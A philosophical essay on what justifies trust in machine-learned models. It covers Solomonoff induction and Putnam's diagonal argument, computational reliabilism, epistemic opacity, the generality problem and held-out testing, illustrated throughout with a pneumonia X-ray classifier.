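Corfield suggested that the Bayesian view might unify his four types of justification, and it can reproduce much of what the others provide. In the held-out test with 100 errors in 2,000 images, someone who began by treating all error rates as equally probable would now expect a rate of 5.0% and be 95% sure that it was between about 4.1% and 6.0%. A Bayesian can also say how probable it is that the particular rule ERM returned has a low true risk, which the probabilistic bounds do not provide. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that proofs about pragmatic Bayesian learning and about ERM use essentially the same techniques, and that cross-validation is closely connected to Bayesian methods.

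Still, unlike the originals, the Bayesian versions depend on someone's beliefs. A held-out estimate is unbiased and a regret bound holds on every sequence, whatever anyone's prior is. The engineers can therefore give their test result to managers at the second hospital who have different opinions about the program. If they gave them a posterior instead, the managers would have to work out how much of it came from the X-rays and how much from the engineers' prior. The Bayesian view explains why someone with given beliefs should take notice of a test, but people who start from different beliefs still need the other three types of justification to persuade one another.

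### Where the prior comes from

The main objection to the Bayesian justification is that coherence doesn't determine the prior. The table shows the probability that each of three managers, all following Bayes' rule, assigns to an error on the next X-ray.

| Prior over error rates | After 2 errors in 10 | After 100 errors in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 20%, equally probable | 17% | 5% |
| All rates equally probable | 25% | 5% |
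| Certainly 50% | 50% | 50% |

More data brings the first two managers into agreement but has no effect on the third. The general theorem behind this is that a learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if its prior gives positive weight to the true source of the data. The natural advice is to leave no hypothesis out of the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this matters more for a Bayesian than for a statistician who tests one hypothesis after another, because the Bayesian has to include every hypothesis at the start, while the statistician can think of new ones along the way.

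No prior can give positive weight to every possible source, because there are too many of them to list. But a computer program is a finite string of symbols, so we can number all the programs. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed using them as the hypotheses. In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a program that calculates a probability Pᵢ(x) for every sequence of outcomes x. If program i is ℓᵢ bits long, the mixture is

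M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) Pᵢ(x).

A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a program of 20 bits gets about one in a million. The weights add up to at most 1 if the programs are written in a suitable way. The bound for mixtures then limits M's regret relative to a 100-bit program to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, over any number of patients.

Sterkenburg separates two claims people make for the mixture M. One is that M is reliable for every computable source. That is true, but it helps only if the world is computable, and the statistician Mark Schervish joked that nature doesn't seem to share statisticians' computational limits. The other is that M is optimal, because people can use only computable methods, whatever nature is like, and M does nearly as well as any of them. This is close to Reichenbach's hope for a method that succeeds if any method does.

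### Putnam's diagonal argument

If only computable methods count as usable, M should be computable too. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can do what M does. He was arguing against Carnap's attempt to construct a universal inductive logic, but the argument is general.

For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence of 0s and 1s that it predicts badly. Each outcome is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the actual outcome a probability above one half, so its logarithmic loss is at least 693 nats after 1,000 rounds. But the sequence is computable, because the predictor is, and a program that calculates the sequence predicts it with no loss.

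The resulting sequence can be very simple. The manager who thinks all error rates equally probable will, after k errors in n cases, give the next error a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If we write 1 for an error, the first probability is 1/2, so the first outcome is 1. The next three probabilities are 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, which makes the outcomes 0, 1 and 0. The sequence alternates forever. Most people would see the pattern quickly, but the manager never will, because exchangeable beliefs ignore order.

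Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous around 1970, tried to avoid this problem by allowing programs that may get stuck and never answer. No program can list all and only the programs that always answer, because we could use such a list to write a program that always answers but differs from every program on it. It is easy to list all programs, including those that get stuck, and the same argument fails for that list, because a program that has to differ from a stuck program's answer will wait forever for that answer.

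If a program may stop after producing x, the probabilities of "x then 0" and "x then 1" can add up to less than the probability of x. Mathematicians call such assignments semi-measures. A semi-measure is semi-computable if some program can approximate its values from below, with estimates that never decrease. The weighted mixture of all semi-computable semi-measures is also semi-computable, so this class, unlike the class of computable measures, contains a universal member.

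Sterkenburg argues that the problem returns when we use the mixture to predict. The probability that the next outcome is a 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and a ratio of two rising estimates can go down as well as up. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that these predictions are not semi-computable. The estimates converge, but nobody can tell how close they are to their limit at any given time. Anyone who uses them has to stop calculating at some point, and if a computable rule decides when, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

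Ebtekar and colleagues accept that M is an idealisation but reply that a sequence on which it fails would take impractically long to construct. One would have to wait for even the slowest programs of a given length to finish, and that time grows with the length faster than any computable function.

### Which programs are short?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The polynomial rule fitted the observations 4, 8 and 11 as well as "return x" did, and someone could design a language with a one-symbol command for it. In that language, the polynomial rule would be simpler than "return x".

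The usual answer is that the choice of prior makes only a limited difference. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the priors for any two universal machines agree up to constant factors, and that specialists only prove theorems that hold for every such machine. The constants arise because each machine needs an interpreter to run the other's programs, and they can be large. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, switching machines can add up to 693 to the bound on total loss. A hospital that predicted 50% for each of 1,000 patients would lose exactly 693, so for those patients the bound may be worthless. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, for sequences of any fixed length, one can get any distribution by choosing a suitable universal machine.

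Sterkenburg cites a 2023 argument by Sven Neth that defenders can't combine two of their replies. The first is that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, since the priors for different machines all converge to the truth if the source is computable. The second is that computable approximations make up for the fact that M is incomputable. Neth argues that the two conflict because computable approximations based on different machines need not converge on the same predictions.

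Averaging over languages doesn't remove the choice either. Young gives every universal machine a weight and mixes their priors to model learning from an unordered set of training examples. Young proves that every such mixture is a Solomonoff prior for some machine, and that every Solomonoff prior can be written as such a mixture. Someone who averages over languages therefore still has to choose the weights, and different weights can produce the same range of priors as different languages do.

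### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues measure simplicity relative to a particular learner rather than absolutely. A program is simple if it is easily accessible to the learner, given everything the learner already has. They call this starting position the learner's information vantage point and model it as a universal computer that can look things up in a store q, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but it is simple from this vantage point because a short command can download it. A published X-ray classifier would be simple for the same reason.

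Their main theorem bounds regret by what a rival knew in advance. Let M_q(x) be the probability that the mixture gives to the data x when its programs can consult q, and let P be a rival whose code is p. If the mixture could consult p as well, a short fixed instruction would let it run the rival, so

P(x) ≤ C × M_{p,q}(x),

where C is a constant that depends only on the reference computer. Dividing by M_q(x) and taking logarithms gives

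regret relative to P ≤ ln [M_{p,q}(x) / M_q(x)] + ln C.

The first term on the right is how much access to the rival's code would have improved the mixture's predictions. It measures the information about the data that was in the rival's code but not in q. A rival with next month's 1,000 diagnoses in its code could have up to about 693 units of this information. A rival with a billion random digits in its code would have almost none, unless the digits happened to match the diagnoses. A bound based on program length would have allowed an enormous regret relative to this second rival.

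A further theorem shows that if a short procedure writes a program, even using random numbers, the program contains on average little more of this extra information about the data than the procedure's length allows. So if everything engineers do is computable, as the physical Church–Turing thesis implies, no rival they could build from q is likely to do much better than M_q.

This guarantee is relative to rival methods, and there is a principled reason for ignoring the rivals it leaves out. It doesn't require the world to be simple, or anyone to believe the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that M_q may still predict badly. If it does, no method the learner could have found would have done much better.

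To apply the theorem to the second hospital, a learner could either treat the new patients as a continuation of the first hospital's sequence, or put the first hospital's records in q and start afresh. After a very long run of 0s at the first hospital, a learner that continues the sequence would be nearly certain of another 0, while one that starts afresh would leave a substantial probability for a 1. Starting afresh gives the second hospital its own regret bound, but each new hospital adds the fixed terms again, so the bound on total regret is worse.

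Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers only logarithmic loss. If the hospital has to answer yes or no, the bound can fail, because M_q, like any other deterministic rule, is wrong every time on some sequence. They also acknowledge that the constant C depends on a reference computer. They propose that people agree on a minimal one and put any other languages they use into q, where a short pointer can refer to them.

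### Occam's razor and the gold standard

Sterkenburg doubts the claim, often made by Solomonoff's supporters, that the theory justifies Occam's razor because it gives short programs more weight. The proof that M converges to the truth requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight, and the same class of predictors can be defined without giving program length a special role, for instance by using any computable set of positive weights. Every prior also favours sequences that are short in some code, since we can always give the more probable sequences shorter names.

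Solomonoff called his theory a "gold standard" for induction that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable universal machine and limit on computing time. The advice to approximate it then amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as you can". An argument for one particular machine would make the advice more specific, but Sterkenburg thinks it would look suspiciously like an argument for a particular inductive bias. He recommends studying the biases of real algorithms and what kinds of data they suit.

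Ebtekar and colleagues argue for a particular machine, and they acknowledge that this is an argument for a bias. They agree with Sterkenburg that "simple" means nothing until we say relative to what. Their answer is better motivated than an arbitrary choice of language, because people can't use information they don't have, but it leaves the objection about approximations. Their computable approximation competes with every program that is both short and fast, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the program it has to match. For a program of 100 bits, that is a factor of roughly 10³⁰. They leave the trade-off between computing time and data to others, so their theorem gives a hospital no reason to prefer one program that it can run in practice over another.

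## Reliabilism about learned models

Reliabilists such as Goldman ask how a belief was formed and how often beliefs formed that way are true, whereas Bayesians ask whether a person's beliefs fit together.

Goldman compared belief-forming processes to espresso machines. A bad machine may produce a good cup by luck, and that cup tastes no worse than a good machine's. But someone with a good machine can expect another good cup tomorrow. Similarly, a radiologist who gets a correct answer from a reliable program will probably get one for the next patient too, unlike someone who guessed correctly. In its original form, reliabilism doesn't require the radiologist to know, or be able to show, that the program is reliable. This makes it attractive to philosophers of computing, because people often can't follow what a computer does.

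### Why nobody can check every step

Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain "know" as being able to access and survey every step that justifies the result. Surveying the steps means checking them all in a finite time. Someone who understands a computer's circuits can do this for a program that prints "hello world", but not for most scientific software.

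Suppose the hospital's neural network performs three billion multiplications for each X-ray. A person who checked one multiplication every second would need 95 years to check a single X-ray. Julian Newman has argued that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, since well-designed programs let people find and correct mistakes. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides the details of one part of a program from people working on another.

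Learned models add a difficulty that more time to check the calculation wouldn't remove. The steps of a simulation carry out equations that scientists chose for a reason. But someone who checked all three billion multiplications in a network would know only that the computer had calculated the network's function correctly, not that the function is right about pneumonia. Humphreys concluded in 2004 that computational science must give up its insistence on transparency. If he is right, the justification for relying on a result has to come from outside the calculation.

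### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek look for it in Goldman's theory. Their principle, computational reliabilism, is that a belief about the results of a computer simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical model it implements, and validation compares its results with measurements.
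- Robustness analysis asks whether differently built models give the same result. For example, Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared an epidemic simulation that represents individual Italians with one that represents whole populations.
- A history of successes and failures shows which methods have lasted.
- Expert knowledge guides how people build the simulation and interpret its results.

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation much stronger, but offer no way to measure the difference. Verification is also less useful for a trained network, since there is usually no separate mathematical model of pneumonia for the network to solve.

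*Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán 2023) extended the account to learned models, and the chapter *Beyond transparency* developed it further. In that chapter, Durán holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. The system includes the people and practices around the program as well as its code. Reliability is a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, so a program that got its first 20 patients right by luck is not reliable, despite its perfect record.

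Durán sorts the evidence, now called reliability indicators, into three types. The right-hand column applies them to the pneumonia program.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Data handling, design, testing, treatment of errors | 100 errors in 2,000 held-out images |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge and established theory that people build into the system | Radiologists label the images by a definition of pneumonia that doctors accept |
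| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication, acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities | Other hospitals repeat the test and discuss the failures |

Durán thinks technical performance is necessary but not sufficient for justified belief in a model's outputs. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on the ranking measure that Zech and colleagues used for X-rays. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán still thinks no one could justifiably believe its outputs, because nothing in the system reflects what psychologists, sociologists or lawyers know about crime.

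It isn't obvious that a reliabilist can say this. If the network really did tend to classify new people correctly, Goldman's theory would count beliefs based on it as justified, however little criminology it contained. The better objection is that a high score on one collection of photographs is weak evidence that the network would classify new people correctly. The two groups of photographs may have differed in ways unrelated to crime, just as X-rays from two hospitals differ in ways unrelated to disease. On this reading, scientific knowledge matters because it helps people judge whether a model that scored well will also do well on new cases.

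BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, illustrates the social indicators. Researchers used it in 2020 to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system drew on established knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists then pointed out that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which made it risky for patients with poor immunity. Durán argues that this debate helped settle when people could rely on the output.

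### From the indicators to one patient

Suppose the program flags an X-ray at the first hospital, and a radiologist comes to believe that the patient has pneumonia. Computational reliabilism justifies this belief in four steps:

1. The radiologist's belief results from the program's output.
2. The indicators are evidence that the program, as this hospital uses it, tends to be right about such patients.
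3. If it does have that tendency, the belief is justified, although nobody has traced how the program arrived at the flag.
4. If somebody doubts that the program is reliable, the radiologist or a colleague can cite the indicators.

Strictly, the justification of the radiologist's belief depends on the program's reliability, not on the evidence of that reliability. If all the indicators were favourable but the program was unreliable, the belief would be unjustified without anybody noticing. Durán avoids a firm view on whether indicators make a system reliable or only give us grounds for calling it reliable. Some seem to do the first and others the second. For example, removing mislabelled images from the training data can improve a program, whereas a held-out test only measures it.

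The same indicators give less reason to trust the model at the second hospital. Durán notes that systems may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Despite its success in the United States, which reporters say IBM exaggerated, only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. This shows that approval in one country may not carry over to another, though it doesn't show that Watson's recommendations were wrong.

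Robustness analysis wouldn't help the second hospital much either. Five networks of different designs, trained on images from the same two hospitals, might all learn to recognise the hospital and so agree for a bad reason. A test on the second hospital's own images would be the most useful indicator.

Durán admits that the account doesn't specify how to weigh indicators or what to do when they conflict. Suppose the program passes its test, but radiologists report that many of its correct flags make no anatomical sense. Computational reliabilism has no rule for deciding which matters more. For now, it works better as a guide to what people should investigate than as a way to calculate whether they may believe an output.

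### Which process has to be reliable?

The process that produces any belief can be described in many ways. Goldman noticed this in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made it into a general objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, someone sees a maple tree through a window and believes it is a maple. The belief results from vision, which is fairly reliable. It also results from recognising maple leaves by sight, which is more reliable, and from judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable. A reliabilist has to say which description determines whether the belief is justified.

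The same question arises for the pneumonia program. Suppose it flagged 400 of the 2,000 held-out images, wrongly in 60 cases, and missed 40 patients who had the disease, making 100 errors in all. Suppose 50 of the flags were on images taken at the bedside with a portable scanner, and 20 of those 50 flags were wrong. Now the program flags a new bedside image.

| Description of the process | Correct in the test |
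|---|---|
| Any answer from this trained model | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) |
| A flag from this trained model | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| A flag on a bedside image | 30 of 50 (60%) |

We could also describe the process more broadly, to include all networks with the same architecture, even those trained on poor data, or the whole pipeline from the scanner to the radiologist's final reading. Or we could describe it so narrowly that it covers only this exact image. A trained model normally gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so that process is either 100% or 0% reliable, and a belief would be justified exactly when it was true. A useful description must lie somewhere between these extremes.

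Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, accept that computational reliabilism doesn't determine the range of cases over which a model is reliable. They discuss a neural network that replaced part of a climate model and became inaccurate when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 degrees, which was outside the range of its training data. Because the network's reliability depended on the amount of warming, a climate scientist would learn very little from hearing it called "reliable" or "unreliable" without a range.

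The usual response is to describe the process more specifically. Buijsman's *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* argues that existing solutions of this kind fail for AI systems, which typically do well on a substantial local range of inputs but badly over all possible inputs. He proposes keeping the process as it is and restricting the range over which we measure its reliability. For a bedside X-ray, a sensible range might be images similar to it. We still have to decide which similarities matter. Radiologists have reason to care about the scanner and the patient's age, but little reason to care about the day of the week.

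In *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa reports a different reply, which is that every major theory of justification has this problem. That seems right for the theories in this field. Someone who relies on the held-out estimate must also choose between 95%, 85% and 60%, and a Bayesian must decide which past patients to treat as exchangeable with the new one. So the objection is no reason to prefer those accounts to reliabilism. But the radiologist still needs an answer, and narrowing the range weakens the evidence, because it leaves 50 flags instead of 400.

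The problem is worse for a language model, because the pneumonia program has only one task, whereas a language model answers questions about drug doses, contract law and medieval history. Suppose a doctor asks a language model for the right dose of an antibiotic for a child with kidney disease. We could measure its reliability over all its answers, its medical answers, its answers about doses, its answers about doses for such children, or its answers to this question in this wording. The narrower categories are more relevant to the child, but tests are more likely to exist for the broader ones.

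We assume that a doctor who has passed medical exams has a general competence that extends to questions the exams left out. We don't need that assumption for a thermometer, because it measures only one thing. Duede, in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), argues that deep learning shares features with both instruments and experts, but that our justifications for believing either to be reliable don't carry over to it. If so, a language model's exam results don't support trust in its other answers in the way that a doctor's do.

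### Who vouches for the indicators?

The indicators can mislead. Durán and Formanek mention a simulation of residential segregation that starts from random arrangements of households. If its random-number generator is faulty, nobody can trust the simulation, however sound the rest is. The hospital's test also depends on something that could be faulty, the radiologists' labels. If 3% of the labels were wrong, a program that disagreed with 5% of them could be wrong about 2% to 8% of the patients in the test.

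Goldman's original theory avoids this regress because it requires only that a process be reliable, not that anyone show it is. But then it can't explain why scientists spend so much effort on validation. Durán and Formanek therefore argue that someone can be justified in believing a result simply because a reliable process produced it, but needs reasons to claim that a particular verification method is reliable. Those reasons form what they call a "retrospective reliability chain", in which each method gets its support from another. The hospital's test relies on labels from radiologists, and confidence in the radiologists relies on laboratory tests and on what later happened to their patients.

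They admit that they can't explain where the chain ends. Sterkenburg and Grünwald faced the same regress over the choice of a hypothesis class, and the same pragmatic answer is available here: people should extend the chain only when they have a real reason to doubt its last link. That answer won't satisfy Hume's sceptic, but it is suitable for a hospital deciding whether to trust a model.

A more practical worry is that some indicators may have little connection with reliability. We could test whether each indicator predicts reliability, for instance by checking whether programs designed with radiologists' help make fewer errors at new hospitals than programs designed without it. Until someone does this, a long list of favourable indicators may be weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

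### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys came to think that reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. In a 2020 talk, he argued that the quality of errors matters as well as their number. A statistically insignificant but serious error, or SIS-error, is a radical and egregious misrepresentation that happens too rarely to affect the system's measured reliability. According to Humphreys, one such error can be enough to make us withdraw our judgement that a system is reliable. Durán (2025) sets out this objection and tries to answer it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*.

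One example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4 and had worked on every earlier flight. On the new rocket, the software failed because a number for horizontal velocity was too large for the space allotted to it. The software's overall failure rate was still low, but it was not reliable for the Ariane 5.

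Durán replies that an SIS-error is either a random accident or a sign that an indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and proposes a response to each:

- For random accidents, run the system at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error returns, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, people may treat it as bad luck and continue to regard the system as reliable.
- An inadequate indicator supports reliability only in certain conditions. A face-recognition program that works on bare faces may fail when people wear masks. People should then suspend their judgement that it is reliable until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
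- An incorrect indicator gives support it shouldn't, as when Wu and Zhang relied on accuracy alone. People may keep using an indicator only until a better one becomes available that would undermine their belief in the output.
- If an indicator is missing, the relevant community has to find the gap through debate and may overrule the other indicators. NarxCare, an American system that monitors prescriptions, wrongly flagged a patient for drug misuse because it counted medicines prescribed for the patient's pets.

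The proposal about random accidents hardly applies to a trained classifier. The pneumonia program will normally repeat its mistake each time someone resubmits the image, so nearly all of its errors count as systematic. The advice to suspend judgement suits a hospital that is replacing its scanners, but only if somebody notices that conditions have changed. The last two responses mainly help people correct their judgement after an error has revealed the problem.

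Durán also doubts that a single SIS-error should always count against a system, since every system makes errors and no epistemology can guarantee certainty. BenevolentAI's suggestion was dangerous for patients with poor immunity, but he thinks it remained reliable for others.

One error can matter so much for a simpler reason, which a reliabilist can accept. It can be strong evidence about how the program will behave elsewhere, even if it hardly changes the program's record. Suppose the program classifies an X-ray as healthy although one lung is almost entirely white, which no radiologist would overlook. Among 10,000 patients, this changes the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points. But suppose also that a program that examines the lungs would miss such a case once in 100,000 times, while one that relies on marks left by the scanner would miss it once in 100. The error then multiplies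 the odds that the program relies on scanner marks rather than the lungs by 1,000.

### Whether one has to see inside

Many philosophers and computer scientists still think that justification requires some insight into how the model produced its output. Durán calls this position transparency. It requires a trace of how the algorithm reached the output, and the believer must have reasons to think the trace is correct. One tool for this, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue against it.

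The best argument for transparency is that a track record doesn't help a doctor tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who relies on an opaque system and has evidence that it functions reliably. They argue that the doctor's belief in the diagnosis could still easily be false, relative to the doctor's perspective. On the common view that people don't know something they could easily have been wrong about, the doctor doesn't know the diagnosis. The argument is about knowledge in high-stakes medicine, so a reliabilist could accept that the doctor lacks knowledge and still call the belief justified.

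In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen makes a related argument about scientific communities. Scientists have to rely on one another's work, and on a widely held view this requires trusting people who can take responsibility for it. If even the developers can't understand how a system reaches its results, nobody can take that responsibility. Peters answered that the argument depends on internalist assumptions we don't have to accept. In a further reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) adds that human thinking is opaque too, and that people can take appropriate responsibility for systems they don't fully understand. Similarly, a laboratory head can answer for a technician's work without knowing how the technician's brain recognises a cell.

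Durán objects to transparency because it is circular to justify an output by citing the functions that computed it. Wu and Zhang could have explained exactly which facial measurements led to the label "criminal" without giving anyone a reason to believe it. So an explanation isn't sufficient, but it may still be useful. If LIME revealed that a flag depended on a metal marker at the edge of the X-ray, the radiologist would have a good reason to ignore the flag. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, criticises the attempt to bypass opacity, and elsewhere stresses the importance of a system's internal properties. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes a middle position, in which access to these properties contributes to a case for reliability but is often optional.

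### Two models that always agree

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask what people can learn about the world by looking inside a reliable model. They consider three cases, two involving chest X-rays.

The first comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, whose networks detected a viral infection well on held-out images. Explanation tools showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the letters that indicate the patient's left or right side. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which the markers helped identify. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

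In the second case, a misleading feature occurs with the disease in every population anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest the example of how staff position patients for the X-ray. Suppose one model detects disease and another detects positioning. If the two features always occur together in the available patients, the models make the same predictions, and testing more such patients won't distinguish them. Testing a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but someone has to create that case deliberately or find a ward that positions everybody alike. Doing either requires knowing something about X-rays that the test results don't contain.

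In the third case, two models give the right answer for every possible input. One works the same way as the phenomenon, and the other uses a different mechanism. Both are perfectly reliable, and a faithful explanation of each describes that model correctly. A scientist who has only one of them can't tell from its reliability and explanation whether its mechanism exists in nature. Oh and Jin conclude that even perfect reliability and perfectly faithful explanations don't justify claims about a phenomenon's structure, though they may suggest hypotheses, which then need outside evidence.

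This conclusion does not affect whether belief in a single output is justified, as Oh and Jin accept. If two models are right about every patient, a radiologist has equally good reason to believe either. The difference between the models matters only to someone who wants to know how pneumonia produces the patterns in an X-ray.

The case of the positioned patients is different because those two models agree only on the patients available for testing. If another hospital positions its patients differently, one model will continue to work and the other will fail. How a model works is therefore relevant to belief in its outputs whenever people use it beyond the cases they have tested. An explanation tool could show the second hospital's radiologists that the program responds to positioning, but they would still need their own knowledge of anatomy and of how staff take X-rays to recognise that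 as a problem. The most plausible form of transparency therefore supplements computational reliabilism as one more indicator, rather than replacing it.

### What the believer has to contribute

Reliabilists about computers tend to discuss the machine. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that a program's output leads to a belief only once a person has read and interpreted it, so the process that must be reliable includes that person. In their example, a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, whereas a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another.

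A radiologist who believed all 400 of the pneumonia program's flags would be right 85% of the time. A colleague who knew the program was less accurate on bedside images, and withheld judgement on the 50 flags from those images, would be right about 310 of the other 350, or 89%. The colleague's beliefs are more reliable, even though both radiologists use the same trained model.

According to Schmidt and Blatt, whether 85% is enough depends on what is at stake. They draw on a well-known example in which someone remembers that a bank opens on Saturdays and decides to deposit a cheque then. Many people would say that this person knows the bank will be open if a delay would lead only to a small fine, but would want the person to check if a delay would be disastrous. Similarly, an error rate that is acceptable for sorting archived X-rays may be too high for choosing a treatment. Some philosophers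 disagree, holding that the stakes affect only what people should do, not what they are justified in believing. On either view, the hospital would need stronger evidence before using the model to choose a treatment, so the dispute matters more for the theory of justification than for the radiologist's decisions.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that responsible people can't rest their justification entirely on facts they are unaware of. Such people need their own reasons to think the process is reliable, and better reasons when more is at stake. This adds an internalist requirement to a theory that began without one, though Durán and Formanek had already moved in that direction by asking scientists to defend their methods.

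Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that users should add the output of even a very reliable system to their own reasons, not replace those reasons with it, partly because this keeps people's skills in use. A radiologist who sees clear lungs on an image the program has flagged should count that against the flag.

Few doctors or patients could assess a neural network themselves. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think that most people's reasons for trusting one will have to come from certifiers, institutions that examine systems against recognised standards and are open to public criticism. A certifier would need what they call a construction model, which describes the system's main parts, how they work together, what problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. It would also have to examine how users are trained, since their reliability depends on more than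 the program's. A construction model requires some knowledge of the system's inner workings, though far less than a survey of three billion multiplications would. Without that knowledge, a certifier would have little idea what kinds of error to look for.

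## What held-out tests can show

Practitioners rely on held-out tests more than on any other justification for trusting a trained model. Reliabilists treat a test result as one indicator among several, but it can also justify trust on its own, because a short calculation shows how far the result is likely to be from the model's true performance.

### The error bar

The pneumonia program got 100 of its 2,000 held-out images wrong. The engineers had fixed the program before they tested it, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single function applies. Setting its bound, 2e^(−2nε²), to 5% and solving for the margin ε gives

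ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 2,000) ) ≈ 0.030.

With 95% confidence, the true risk is within about 3 percentage points of 5%. The inequality allows for the worst case, an error rate near one half, where results vary most. An exact calculation for 100 errors in 2,000 narrows the range to roughly 4% to 6%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

The calculation doesn't depend on where the program came from, so it would be the same for a straight line, a network with a billion parameters or a rule somebody guessed. A hospital that can get 2,000 extra labelled images therefore doesn't need the uniform convergence on which Sterkenburg bases the case for ERM.

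### Cross-validation

Engineers who can't spare images for a separate test set can use cross-validation to estimate error as well as to choose between candidates. They split their 10,000 training images into ten parts of 1,000, leave out each part in turn, and average the error rates on the ten left-out parts.

Each of the ten rates is an unbiased estimate of how well the algorithm does, on average, when it learns from 9,000 images. The hospital will use a model trained on all 10,000, which will probably be a little better. If the algorithm's expected true risk is 5.2% with 9,000 images and 5.0% with 10,000, cross-validation will give 5.2% on average, which is why statisticians call cross-validation nearly unbiased.

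The estimate applies to the algorithm, averaged over the training sets it might have received, not to the one model the hospital installs. Its error bar is also harder to calculate, because any two of the ten models share 8,000 of their 9,000 training images and so their error rates are not independent. Treating the 10,000 results as independent trials can make the error bar too narrow.

A more serious limitation is that all ten parts come from the same hospital. If every image carries the same misleading mark, each model can learn to use it and will score better on its test for doing so. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (2019), a report from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, recommends also checking the quality of the data, acknowledging the role of subjective judgement, and submitting models to wider peer review.

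### Popper's dimension and Vapnik's

An error bar quantifies uncertainty but doesn't explain how passing a test bears on a claim. Karl Popper held that evidence can refute a universal theory but can never make it more probable, so the most a theory can do is survive severe attempts to refute it. Learning theory seems to contain a similar idea, since data can never count against a hypothesis class that can fit any labeling.

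Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, examined how close the likeness is. Popper had defined a theory's dimension as d if no d observations can refute it but some set of d + 1 can. Take the theory that a straight line separates sick patients from healthy ones on the engineers' graph. No two patients can refute it, but three can if they lie on one straight line in the order sick, healthy, sick, so its Popper dimension is 2. The VC dimension of lines is 3, because it depends on the most favourable arrangement of the points, while Popper's depends on the least favourable. Each added feature raises the VC dimension by one, but Popper's stays at 2.

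Corfield and his co-authors think Popper made mistakes, such as regarding sine curves as simple, but that he was also interested in a different activity from learning theory. A learning theorist takes whatever data arrive and asks how often a classifier will err on more data of the same kind, while Popper's scientist searches for cases that could refute a hypothesis. Suppose someone claims that a flat surface separates men from women by weight, height and waist, and the scientist has already found a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm. The scientist would then search for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The three people's measurements would lie on a straight line with the man between the two women, so no flat surface could classify all three correctly.

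Corfield and colleagues find nothing in Popper's main work on how far to trust the predictions of a theory that has survived its tests, even though everybody trusts astronomers about the next eclipse. This gap matters to a hospital deciding whether to rely on a learned model. They suggest that a bound on future error might have satisfied Popper, since it concerns a theory's probable accuracy rather than the probability that the theory is true.

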